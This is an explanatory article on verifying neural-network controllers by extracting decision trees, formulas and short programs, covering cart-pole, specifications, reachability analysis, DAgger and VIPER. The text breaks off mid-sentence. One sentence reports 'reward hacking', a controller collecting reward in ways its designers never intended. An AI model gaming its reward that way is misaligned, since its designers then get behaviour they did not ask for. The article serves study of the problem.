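# Verifying learned controllers by translating them into finite sets of symbolic rules

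## What is a learned controller, and what does verifying one mean?

A controller is a function that takes the current state of a system, or the observations so far, and returns an action. A learned controller gets this function from training rather than from an engineer's equations. The function is usually a neural network, a long chain of sums and simple nonlinear functions whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers called weights. Researchers have trained such networks to play games, handle objects and steer vehicles. Nobody can tell by looking at the weights what a network will do in an untested state, which is a more serious problem in a car or a drug pump than in a game.

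One way around the difficulty is to translate the network into a finite set of if-then rules and prove properties of the rules. A small system makes it easiest to see what such a proof would have to establish.

### Cart-pole and the closed loop

The usual small system is cart-pole. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a frictionless track, and the controller has to keep the pole up by pushing the cart left or right. Gymnasium, a software library of practice tasks for training controllers, documents the standard version on its *Cart Pole* page. The state is four numbers: the cart's position $x$ and velocity $v$, and the pole's angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$. The two actions are a fixed push to the left and a fixed push to the right. Each run, or episode, starts with all four numbers drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends in failure if the pole leans more than 12°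 or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, and otherwise it stops after 500 steps (200 in an older version).

To prove anything about this system one needs an environment model, meaning the equations or transition probabilities that determine how the system responds to an action. For cart-pole, Anderson put the model into a few lines of C, in code that accompanies a 1988 report on neural networks that learn to balance the pole. Google (2020) kept the same equations and constants in a later port of the benchmark. With $F$ for the push, they are

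$$c=\frac{F+m_p\,l\,\omega^2\sin\theta}{m_c+m_p},\qquad \dot\omega=\frac{g\sin\theta-c\cos\theta}{l\left(\frac{4}{3}-\frac{m_p\cos^2\theta}{m_c+m_p}\right)},\qquad \dot v=c-\frac{m_p\,l\,\dot\omega\cos\theta}{m_c+m_p}.$$

Here $F$ is +10 or −10, the cart's mass $m_c$ is 1, the pole's mass $m_p$ is 0.1, the pole's half-length $l$ is 0.5, and $g$ is 9.8. Every 0.02 seconds, the program updates each of the four state variables by adding 0.02 times that variable's current rate of change.

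Suppose the cart stands still at the centre and the pole leans 0.05 radians (about 3°) to the right, without turning. The controller pushes right. The equations give $\dot\omega\approx-13.8$ and $\dot v\approx 9.7$, so one step later the cart is moving right at about 0.19 metres per second and the pole is turning back towards upright at about 0.28 radians per second. The angle has not changed yet and starts to shrink in the following step. By then the controller has received the new state and chosen another push, which may add to the effect of the first or counteract it.

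This circular arrangement is called the closed loop. If $\pi$ is the controller and $f$ is the environment model, the loop is $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,\pi(s_t))$, where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$. Whether the pole falls depends on both the controller and the environment, so the same controller may succeed with a short pole and fail with a long one. In many systems the next state is partly random, so the model gives a probability for each possible next state. Such a model, with rewards added, is called a Markov decision process.

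### Training and the average return

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The designer assigns a reward to each step (in cart-pole, +1 until the episode ends), and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formulates the aim as finding the controller with the highest expected return, averaged over the starting states and any randomness in the environment. Anderson's program is an early and simple example. One small network estimates from the current state how well things are going, and another outputs the probability of a push to the right. The program draws a push with that probability, computes the next state and compares the new estimate with the old. It then shifts the weights to make the same push more likely in similar states if things went better than expected, and less likely if they went worse. In the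 sample output at the end of the code, the controller fails 4,638 times and then keeps the pole up for 180,000 steps, an hour of simulated time.

The average return is also the usual score for a finished controller, but it is a poor guide to safety. A cart-pole controller could last all 500 steps from 999 starting states, drop the pole at step 30 from one other, and still average 499.53 out of 500. On a real machine, that one failure might be all that matters. The reward may also leave out part of what the designer wants, which better averaging would not fix. One result, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), is "reward hacking", where a controller collects reward in a way its designers never intended.

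### Kinds of specification

Verification therefore starts from a specification, an exact statement of what the closed loop must do. The two kinds that matter most here have short formulas, which König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, a method for verifying and retraining decision trees, write as follows. An invariance specification requires the system never to leave a safe set:

$$\forall s_0\in S_0\;\;\forall t\le n:\; s_t\in S_{\text{safe}}.$$

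The state must be safe at every step $t$ up to the horizon $n$, from every permitted starting state $s_0$. For cart-pole, König and colleagues use the benchmark's range of starting states as $S_0$ and its limits on angle and position as the boundary of $S_{\text{safe}}$. They set $n=200$, which is four seconds of balancing at 0.02 seconds a step.

The claim depends on the set of starting states $S_0$ as much as on the safe set. Anderson's program draws its starting states from a far wider range, which includes a pole that already leans 0.20 radians and is turning outward at 2 radians per second. One step later the angle is 0.24 radians, past the limit of 0.2094, whichever way the controller pushes, so no controller can satisfy the specification for that range.

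A proof holds only up to its horizon, so a proof for 200 steps doesn't cover step 201. Claims about an unlimited future need a different kind of argument, often a barrier certificate. This is a function of the state that is negative at every permitted starting state. A run would have to push the function across zero to reach the unsafe region, and the certificate shows that no run can.

A reachability specification requires the system to arrive somewhere in time:

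$$\forall s_0\in S_0\;\;\exists t\le n:\; s_t\in S_{\text{goal}}.$$

The standard example is mountain car, in which a weak car at the bottom of a valley has to rock back and forth until it has enough energy to climb out. König and colleagues require it to reach the top of the right-hand hill within 200 steps from every starting position in the valley that the task allows. Many practical requirements join the two formulas, so that a robot must reach its goal and avoid obstacles on the way; the literature calls these reach-avoid specifications. (Reachability *analysis*, which comes up below, is a method of proof, and people use it for invariance as much as for reachability.)

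In control theory, a closed loop is stable around a target state if every run that starts within some region around the target, called the region of attraction, converges to the target over time. A controller can keep a pole upright without being stable in this sense. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a cart-pole network and a decision tree copied from it that both had a perfect score of 200, though neither was stable. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height, which it can do while swaying forever.

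Local robustness is a property of the controller alone. A controller is $\varepsilon$-robust at a state $s_0$ if it chooses the same action in every state whose coordinates all lie within $\varepsilon$ of those of $s_0$, so a small sensor error cannot change the decision. Bastani and colleagues studied it mainly because they could check it without knowing the dynamics. But robustness does not guarantee that a controller works, since one that always pushes left would be perfectly robust but let the pole fall. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, makes the general point that tools which examine a network in isolation cannot establish that a closed loop stays safe over time.

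If the environment is random, an absolute guarantee may be impossible, and the specification becomes a probability bound, such as at most a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the safe set within $n$ steps. König and colleagues say that no probabilistic guarantee is sufficient for safety-critical uses. That seems too strong for systems with real randomness, where a proved bound may be the best available, though the bound depends on the model's probabilities being right.

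Manganaris and colleagues describe temporal logics, which can express richer requirements. These formal languages have operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", and can require, for example, that a robot repeatedly visit two offices and never enter the conference room while it is busy. According to Manganaris and colleagues, supporting more complex specifications usually reduces scalability and requires stronger assumptions about the environment and the controller.

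### Testing, verification and soundness

Testing means choosing some starting states, running the closed loop from each and checking the results. Falsification is a form of testing that uses an optimiser to search for a run that breaks the specification. Both are good at finding faults and require little knowledge of the system's internals, but failing to find a fault doesn't prove that none exists. If a thousand independent runs all succeed, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 starts in 1,000 fail. Failures can be much rarer than that. König and colleagues found a cart-pole tree with a near-maximal average return that fails from 12 of 100 million sampled starts, and a thousand test runs would have about one chance in 8,000 of hitting such a start. Anderson's hour of balancing is one run from one start, by a controller that picks its pushes partly at random.

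Verification covers every permitted start at once. There are infinitely many of them, so no one can run them one by one, and the usual method, reachability analysis, works on whole sets of states. It begins with $S_0$ and computes the set of states the loop can be in one step later, then the set after that:

$$S_{i+1}=\{f(s,\pi(s)) : s\in S_i\}.$$

If none of these sets touches the unsafe region up to step $n$, the invariance specification holds.

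The exact reachable sets can rarely be computed. VALU3S's *Reachability-analysis-based verification for safety-critical hybrid systems*, a research project's description of the method, notes that the exact problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve it in every case. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. The simplest choice is a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each variable.

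Suppose a cart coasts without any push, and its position and velocity each start between −0.05 and 0.05. After one step, its position is between −0.051 and 0.051, and its velocity is still between −0.05 and 0.05. The box with those limits includes a cart at 0.051 moving left at 0.05, but that cart would have had to start at 0.052, which is outside the permitted range. So the box contains a state that no run can reach. The excess is tiny, but the next box has to enclose everything that follows from this one, so the excess can grow over many steps.

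A verifier is sound if its verdict "safe" is always true of the model. Over-approximation preserves soundness, because if the larger set stays clear of the unsafe region, the true set inside it does too. An "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm, because the overlap with the unsafe region may consist entirely of states that no run reaches. One way to check is to look for an actual run that fails. Details such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic can make a verifier unsound, so König and colleagues round every bound outwards.

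Even a sound proof applies only to a model of the system. In a textbook chapter on software quality, Pezze and Young define verification as checking that two descriptions are consistent, and validation as checking against actual needs. A proof for cart-pole checks a controller against a formula and three equations of motion. The equations leave out friction in the track, so the proof does not show whether friction matters on the real cart.

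### Extract, check, then use or revise

Set-based verification applied directly to a neural network has to approximate both the network and the environment, and the error in each approximation increases the error in the other. Bastani and colleagues proposed verifying a decision tree instead. They train a network by reinforcement learning, record which actions it chooses in the states it encounters, and fit a decision tree to the record. A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in actions, and each path through it is a rule, such as "if the pole leans right by more than 0.01 and is not already turning back, push right". They then give a verifier the tree, the environment model and the specification. If the verifier proves that the tree meets the specification, the tree is ready for use. If it finds a counterexample, a state or run that violates the specification, someone revises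 the tree and checks it again.

Rules help because they divide the state space into regions, each with a simple response. In König and colleagues' trees, for example, the action is constant within a region. The verifier can split a set of states along the region boundaries and apply the equations to each piece with $F$ fixed, so the controller no longer adds uncertainty of its own when the sets are boxes.

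This approach is worth using only if we can find the rules, we can check them, and the result applies to the controller that people deploy. The rules we find must still perform the controller's task. A tree that copies the network in 99% of states may go wrong in the 1% where a mistake is fatal, but copying the network in every state may require an enormous tree.

Checking the rules requires a model of the environment that uses the same variables as the rules. It also requires memory and time, and both run out as the number of state variables, rules and steps grows. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the Atari game Pong, so they could prove only local robustness for their Atari controller. To prove that a controller never loses, they had to build a toy version of the game.

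A proof about the tree applies fully to the installed controller only if engineers install the tree itself. If they install the network and keep the tree as a description of it, the proof applies only as far as the two agree, and that agreement is usually measured by testing sampled states. A controller that keeps adapting in use, as NASA's neural flight controller did, can also drift away from rules extracted earlier. In the toy Pong game, the verifier found a starting position from which the tree missed the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it failed from others.

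## What forms can the rules take?

A rule pairs a condition on the state with an action, or with a formula that computes one. Researchers have used many forms, from lists of numerical limits to short Python programs. The choice of form affects how many rules are needed to describe a behaviour and how much work it takes to verify them.

### Interval rules and decision trees

The plainest rule puts limits on single variables and joins them with AND:

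$$\text{if } l_1\le x_1\le u_1\ \text{ and }\ \dots\ \text{ and }\ l_d\le x_d\le u_d,\ \text{ then } a.$$

If a rule leaves out a variable, the limits for that variable are infinite. The states that satisfy a rule's condition form a box, which suits verifiers that work with boxes. Overlaps are easy to find because two boxes overlap only if their ranges overlap in every variable.

A decision tree generates interval rules that fit together. In the definition that Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, use, every inner node compares one variable with a constant and every leaf holds an action. Here is a tree for cart-pole with two tests, one on the pole's angle $\theta$ and one on its angular velocity $\omega$:

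```
θ ≤ 0.01?
   yes: push left
   no:  ω < 0?
           yes: push left
           no:  push right
```

The tree's three paths give three rules:

1. If $\theta\le 0.01$, push left.
2. If $\theta>0.01$ and $\omega<0$, push left.
3. If $\theta>0.01$ and $\omega\ge 0$, push right.

The three rules cover every state without overlap. If the angle is at most 0.01, only rule 1 applies. If it is greater, exactly one of rules 2 and 3 applies, depending on whether $\omega$ is negative. The rules from a tree of any size also cover every state without overlap, because each test sends a state down exactly one branch.

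The pole from the earlier example, which leans 0.05 radians to the right without turning, falls under rule 3, and the controller pushes right. One step later the pole is turning back, so rule 2 applies and the controller pushes left. (The tree is only an illustration. Neither test involves the cart's position, so nothing keeps the cart on the track.)

Even when a tree covers every state, a leaf may hold an action that is unavailable in some of its states. In those states, Andriushchenko and colleagues choose randomly among the available actions instead. This keeps their trees small, but any proof has to allow for the random choice.

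### Gaps, contradictions and default rules

A list of rules written by hand or collected one at a time has no such guarantee. Suppose a list contains only "if $\theta>0.01$, push right" and "if $\omega<0$, push left". A pole at $\theta=0.05$ and $\omega=-0.28$ satisfies both conditions, so the rules prescribe opposite pushes. An upright, motionless pole satisfies neither, so the controller has no action.

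Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues (2016), in *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables*, gave exact definitions of both faults for the rule tables that businesses use, for example to grade loans. If $C_k(s)$ means that state $s$ satisfies the condition of rule $k$, a list has no gaps when

$$\forall s:\; C_1(s)\lor C_2(s)\lor\dots\lor C_p(s),$$

and no overlaps when $C_i(s)$ and $C_j(s)$ are never both true for two different rules. A weaker condition is enough to rule out contradictions: overlapping rules must give the same output.

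Their algorithm treats each rule as a box, sweeps through the variables one after another, and reports the specific gaps and overlaps. To test it, they turned decision trees for loan grades into tables, which had no gaps or overlaps, and then widened or shrank a tenth of the rules. Checking interval rules is fast at the sizes they tested. Finding the gaps took 0.16 seconds for 499 rules on three variables and 18 seconds for 1,496 rules on seven. Finding the overlaps took at most 31 seconds.

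An ordered rule list avoids contradictions by using the first rule whose condition holds. In the example, the pole at 0.05 gets a push to the right if "push right" comes first, and a push to the left if the order is reversed. However, readers can no longer interpret a rule without checking the rules before it. With "push right" first, the second rule means "if $\omega<0$ and $\theta\le0.01$, push left".

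An earlier rule can also mask a later one completely. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in the best controller that a language model wrote for a simulated steel-rolling mill. One branch splits the last reduction in thickness into two gentler passes, but it never runs because an earlier rule handles all those cases with a single pass.

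A default rule ("otherwise, do this") comes last and has no condition. It closes every gap and can shorten a list considerably. The tree above becomes "if $\theta>0.01$ and $\omega\ge0$, push right; otherwise push left". But a list with a default always passes the check for gaps, even if the default action is wrong for states that nobody thought about.

The same steel controller had this problem. While rolling a slab down to 2 mm, it reached a thickness of 5.400015 mm. The largest permitted reduction was 3.4 mm, so the slab was 0.000015 mm too thick for the finishing-pass rule to apply. The last "otherwise" branch then output a reduction of about 0.5 mm. The simulator ignored it because it was under 1 mm, and the same state repeated until the episode ended. Siboni and colleagues had proved three safety properties of this controller, including that it never rolls the steel too thin, but none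 of their specifications required it to make progress. Where stopping is safe, a better default would be to stop the machine and raise an alarm.

### Diagonal boundaries and linear tests

Interval rules are bad at expressing relations between variables. For example, a sensible cart-pole controller might push right whenever $5\theta+\omega>0$, so a pole leaning right gets a push to the right unless it is already turning back fast enough. On the rectangle where $\theta$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2 and $\omega$ between −1 and 1, the boundary between the two actions is a diagonal. Single-variable tests can only approximate this diagonal with a series of steps, which *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* calls a "staircase-like structure".

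Suppose we cut the rectangle into 25 vertical strips and cut each strip at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle. This takes 49 tests and produces 50 rules, which differ from the diagonal on 1% of the rectangle. Halving this error takes twice as many strips. The errors all lie along the diagonal, and a controller that keeps a pole balanced may spend much of its time there.

A linear test removes the staircase. Its form is

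$$a_1x_1+a_2x_2+\dots+a_dx_d+b>0,$$

and a tree with such tests is called an oblique tree. One test now does the work of 49. The regions are no longer boxes, though, so a verifier that uses boxes has to enclose each slanted piece in a larger box or cut it into many small ones. Good linear tests are also harder to find. By Murthy and colleagues' count, 1,000 recorded states with four variables allow 4,000 different single-variable tests but up to about 660 billion linear ones. Tools such as *dtControl* (2020), which turns controllers into decision trees, therefore search by heuristics.

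Linear tests can also be hard to interpret, since nobody measures a quantity like $5\theta+\omega$. Sometimes the sum does have a meaning. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) compares the sum to a bridge health index, a weighted score for the condition of a bridge's parts, and the threshold to the trigger for maintenance. Another compromise is to allow only two variables per test, so that people can still draw the boundary, as *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) points out.

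### Algebraic formulas

If the action is a number, such as a force or a steering angle, a leaf that holds a constant makes the output jump at every boundary. A leaf can hold a linear formula instead, and for some systems one formula is enough without any tree. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, imitated a neural network that balances a pendulum and obtained

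$$a=-12.05\,\eta-5.87\,\omega,$$

where $\eta$ is the pendulum's angle. If the pendulum leans right and is turning further right, both terms push it back. A polynomial formula like this one gives exactly one output for every state, so gaps and overlaps cannot occur. It also fits straight into the equations of motion, and Zhu and colleagues proved with a barrier certificate that the pendulum never falls from starting angles up to 20°.

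Formulas can also choose between separate actions by giving each one a score. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) print a controller for mountain car with three linear scores. When the car stands still at position −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, the scores are 0.09 for pushing left, −0.53 for not pushing and 0.44 for pushing right, so the controller pushes right.

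A single smooth formula is a poor way to express sudden switches or exceptions, such as "brake fully if the door is open". A compact formula can also perform well on average but badly on some runs, as *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) showed for pendulum and cart-pole controllers.

### Ensembles and fuzzy rules

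In a tree ensemble, several trees vote on which action the controller takes. Murthy and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles classified examples more accurately than single trees. The combined vote is hard to read, even when each tree is easy to read. Converting an ensemble into ordinary rules requires finding every region in which each tree's decision stays fixed. Ten trees with seven tests each can divide the cart-pole state space into more than 100,000 boxes.

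Fuzzy rules overlap on purpose. Their conditions hold to a degree $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the controller takes a weighted average of the rules' outputs $u_i$:

$$u=\frac{\sum_i w_i u_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

For example, one rule might be "if the pole leans right, apply a force of +10" and another "if the pole leans left, apply −10". The weight of "leans right" could rise steadily from 0 at −0.1 radians to 1 at +0.1, and the weight of "leans left" could be 1 minus that. At 0.05 radians the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the weighted average force is +5. The output changes smoothly and can never exceed the largest force in the rules, which makes limits on the force easy to prove. But a verifier can no longer treat the rules one at a time, and rules of this kind can still leave gaps, because the formula divides by zero where every weight is zero.

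### Short programs

Programs can combine all these elements. The historical case is Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, who designed a small language for controllers and searched it for programs that imitate a trained network. For a simulated racing car they restricted the search with a "sketch", a grammar for the permitted programs:

$$E ::= C \;\mid\; \textbf{if } B \textbf{ then } E_1 \textbf{ else } E_2.$$

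Here $B$ is a linear test, or several joined by AND and OR, and $C$ is a PID formula, a standard tool of control engineering. A PID formula adds up three terms: the current error, the sum of recent errors, and the latest change. One program that the search found for the accelerator is

$$3.97\,(r-h_t)+0.01\sum_{i=0}^{4}(r-h_{t-i})+48.79\,(h_{t-1}-h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the engine speed at step $t$. The target $r$ is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. The program uses two of the car's 29 sensors.

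The programs drove more slowly than the network, with laps of 61.6 seconds against 54.3 on one track and 159 against 110 on a harder one. On four tracks new to both, the programs finished every time and the network always crashed. Programs without any if-then branches were only 0.04 seconds slower on the first track and about 6 seconds slower on the second. The sketch mattered far more than the branches, since without it the search found no program that could finish a race within twelve hours.

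Verma and colleagues also proved that the accelerator output stays between −54.53 and 53.03 for normal sensor readings. They concede that this bound is not very useful because the simulator limits the output anyway. Like local robustness, the bound is a property of the controller alone.

Readable programs let people catch mistakes that they wouldn't spot in a table of network weights. The mountain-car program in the paper's appendix pushes left if the position is below 0.2498 and the velocity is above 0.0035, and otherwise pushes right. With the benchmark's usual numbering of actions, it mostly pushes against the car's motion and would leave the car in the valley, so the printed version probably has a sign error.

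More recent work has language models write the programs, usually in Python. In *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, repeatedly revised programs for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land gently. The best program has 59 lines. It is mostly an ordered list of threshold rules for high, middle and low altitude, such as "above 0.6, fire the main engine if falling faster than 1", and it does nothing by default. It landed successfully 70% of the time, against 60% for a network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but its average reward was lower (144 against 214). Guo and colleagues scored each program on ten episodes, so the difference in success may be a single landing.

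Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, also showed the language model images of each program's behaviour. Their Lunar Lander programs averaged 1.09 in training but 0.82 on new test cases, on a scale where a score above 1 means every landing succeeded. PPO's score dropped less, from 1.03 to 0.85. In a car-racing game, the programs did slightly better than PPO on new tracks. A stronger language model, GPT-5-mini, reached the maximum training score in that game with about a sixth of the attempts.

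Without a fixed grammar, the language model can use any construction, including some the verifier may not support. Siboni and colleagues used Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to prove three safety properties for all 174 of their Python controllers. They had to test many of the other properties instead of proving them, because the translation into Z3 could not handle arrays and helper functions.

### Finite and bounded

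A rule set is finite if it has finitely many rules, even if they cover infinitely many states. It is bounded if its size stays under a limit fixed in advance. For a rule list, the natural limits are on the number of rules and the number of tests per rule. For a tree, a limit on depth covers both, because a tree of depth $k$ has at most $2^k$ leaves and at most $k$ tests on any path. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead limits the number of leaves.

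Cyranka and colleagues limit the number of operators in a formula. Verma and colleagues allow at most five nested if-statements in a program. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits programs to a depth of four and reports that deeper ones perform better but are harder to understand. Programs also need limits on loops and on how much of the past they can use. The sums in Verma and colleagues' programs cover only the last five readings, whereas finite-state controllers compress the past into a fixed number of memory states.

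A tight limit on a tree's depth can worsen performance. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a robot in a slippery maze, where the best controller takes 12.8 steps on average and requires a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps, which may be acceptable in exchange for a smaller tree.

The sizes of controllers are hard to compare across forms. Murthy and colleagues note that an oblique tree with fewer leaves may still contain more information, because each test is more complex. Kohler and colleagues tried to find a common measure. They copied trained networks into about 40,000 simpler controllers, including trees, linear formulas and very small networks, and rewrote the best ones as plain Python without loops or array operations. They then used the time needed to compute an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the program's length in bytes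 as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole controller.

The two measures gave different rankings. Trees were fast because each decision uses only one path, but a small network could be shorter than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No form offered the best balance of size and performance on every task. A small network did best on Lunar Lander and a tree on Pong.

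## How are rules extracted from a trained network?

Extraction methods search for rules that produce the same actions as a trained network, or at least actions that work as well. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, sorted the early methods partly by how much they use the network's internals. Some methods use the weights, and others use only the network's outputs for a set of inputs. Most methods for controllers work from recorded outputs, so their success depends heavily on the choice of inputs.

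### Reading the weights or querying the network

A weight-reading, or "decompositional", method describes each unit of the network by a rule and then combines the rules layer by layer. Suppose a unit has three yes/no inputs, each with weight 2, and switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 3. One active input gives 2 and two give 4, so the unit is on exactly when at least two inputs are. The method records this as a rule and substitutes it into the rules for the next layer. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to a routine of this general sort, which Gallant devised in the late 1980s to explain the conclusions of a simple network.

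This approach suits few modern controllers. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found most of the methods suitable only for shallow networks. Weight-reading methods also assume that each unit's output takes a few separate values, but in a typical controller the outputs vary smoothly. The search can also become enormous, since a unit with 64 yes/no inputs has about 18 billion billion possible input patterns.

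One approach is to design the network so that rules are easier to extract. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes networks whose units can correspond exactly to operations in a many-valued logic. If every unit meets the required condition, the extracted formula computes the same function as the network. Otherwise the method has to approximate, and it measures the error. This approach doesn't help someone who already has an ordinary network.

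A query-only (or "pedagogical") method treats the network as a function that anyone can evaluate. The classic example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented in the mid-1990s. An ordinary tree-fitting program runs short of data near the bottom of the tree, where each branch holds only a few examples. TREPAN invents more. It generates inputs that satisfy all the tests on the way to a branch, labels them with the network's answers, and in the published experiments considers at least 1,000 examples before it chooses each test. It expands first the branch with the highest value of

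$$\text{reach}\times(1-\text{fidelity}),$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the branch. A branch with 5% of the inputs and 50% fidelity scores 0.025, so it comes before one with 20% of the inputs and 90% fidelity, which scores 0.02.

On four classification tasks, TREPAN's trees agreed with the networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of test cases. They were also more accurate than trees fitted directly to the data. On the heart disease task, the network was right in 84.5% of cases, TREPAN's tree in 81.8%, and a tree fitted by the standard program C4.5 in 71.0%. So training a network first can be worthwhile even if only the tree is used.

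### Why copying recorded actions fails

The most direct way to apply this to a controller is behaviour cloning, which fits a tree (the student) to the recorded states and actions of the network (the teacher). In a closed loop, each action affects the next state, so a mistake by the student can lead it to states the teacher never reached. TREPAN's tasks don't have this problem, because misjudging one patient doesn't change the next patient's record.

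*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes this happening in the game Super Mario Bros. The teacher was a near-optimal planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the recordings didn't show what to do when Mario stands right up against one. The student often ended up there and stayed stuck. More recordings did not help, because they contained more of the same successful jumps.

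The damage can grow with the square of the length of the run. Let $J$ be a controller's expected total cost over $T$ steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the student disagrees with the teacher in a state that the teacher visits. Then

$$J(\text{student})\le J(\text{teacher})+T^2\varepsilon.$$

The student can first go wrong at any of $T$ steps, with a probability of about $\varepsilon$ at each, and that first mistake can spoil up to $T$ later steps. With $T=200$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, mistakes can spoil up to 40 steps per run on average, although the student averages only 0.2 mistakes per run in states the teacher visits.

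This is a worst case, but simple tasks can come close. For example, a program might have to repeat the previous symbol in a sequence made up of two symbols, and slip once in 1,000 steps. If it is always given the correct previous symbol, it makes an average of 0.2 mistakes in 200 steps. If it is given its own previous output, one slip makes every later symbol wrong until the next slip. A formula that Ross and colleagues quote for this kind of problem then gives an average of about 18 mistakes.

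Plain copying is still in use. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits a tree for each agent in a team to 100,000 state–action pairs from 1,000 episodes. The trees have about 1,800 tests at a depth limit of 15 and about 4,200 at a limit of 20. Fidelity is the share of 20,000 held-out pairs on which the tree and the network agree. If these pairs come from the network's own episodes, high fidelity provides little evidence about drift, because the tree is not tested in the states that its own mistakes lead to.

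### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), is to collect training data in the states that the student visits. The first round is ordinary copying. In each later round, the current student controls the system, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in every state the student visits. The algorithm adds these state-action pairs to the earlier data and trains a new student on all of it. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the student that did best in validation.

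A student that gets stuck against an obstacle thus produces many examples of being stuck, each labelled with the way out. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game on a track that floats in space, Ross and colleagues collected one lap of data per round, about 1,000 examples. After 15 rounds, the student never fell off. Students that copied only the expert's laps did not improve with more data. A human expert had to supply all the labels in that game. A neural network can label millions of states with very little compute, so DAgger is well suited to extraction.

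The guarantee is also better:

$$J(\text{student})\le J(\text{teacher})+u\,T\,\varepsilon+O(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the lowest average error that any student of the chosen form could achieve on the states collected over all the rounds. The factor $u$ is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the student's shortfall relative to the teacher grows only in proportion to $T$. In cart-pole, however, one wrong push at a bad moment drops the pole and loses all the remaining reward, so $u$ can be nearly as large as $T$ and the bound is again close to $T^2\varepsilon$.

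### VIPER

DAgger treats all disagreements alike, although most of them may be harmless. Bastani and colleagues observed that many networks also provide an estimate of how much each action is worth, and they built this into an extraction algorithm called VIPER. Let $V(s)$ be the total reward that the teacher expects to collect from state $s$ onwards, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the total if the first action is $a$ and the teacher takes over after that. The loss from choosing $a$ is

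$$\ell(s,a)=V(s)-Q(s,a).$$

When a cart-pole run has 150 steps left and the pole is upright and still, a good teacher can recover from a push in either direction, so both pushes have a value of 150 and the loss is 0. If the pole instead leans right by 0.15 radians and is turning outward at 0.7 radians per second, a push to the right can still save it. But after a single push to the left, the pole passes the 12° limit on the fourth step whatever the controller does next, so that push has a value of 4 and the loss is 146.

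The student's expected total loss over a run equals the teacher's expected return minus the student's. This is because $Q(s,a)$ equals the immediate reward plus the expected $V$ of the next state, so the $V$ terms cancel along the run when the losses are added.

VIPER uses the losses to decide which states matter:

1. Run the current controller for $M$ episodes (the teacher in the first round, and the latest tree after that). Record every state together with the teacher's action.
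2. Add these pairs to the ones from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from the collection, choosing each state with a probability proportional to $V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$, the cost of the worst possible action there.
4. Fit a decision tree to the new training set with CART, a standard algorithm from 1984.
5. After $N$ rounds, compare the $N$ trees in validation and keep the best.

CART builds a tree from the top down. It tries the available variables and thresholds and keeps the test that leaves the actions on each side as uniform as possible. A common measure of how mixed the actions are is $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of action $k$. It is 0 if all the actions are the same and 0.5 for an even mixture of two. CART then repeats the search within each side. VIPER can use CART unchanged because resampling has already made the training set favor states where a wrong action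 does more harm. In the cart-pole example, the state with the pole upright has a weight of 0, so it doesn't appear in the training set.

For training methods that produce action probabilities but no $Q$, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability instead. States in which the network assigns one action a much higher probability than the others then get more weight than states in which the probabilities are similar. This is a weaker guide, since a network can assign one action a high probability even when the choice hardly matters.

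### What VIPER's bound covers

For the version of the algorithm that they analyse, Bastani and colleagues prove that with high probability one of the students satisfies

$$J(\text{student})\le J(\text{teacher})+T\varepsilon+\tilde O(1),$$

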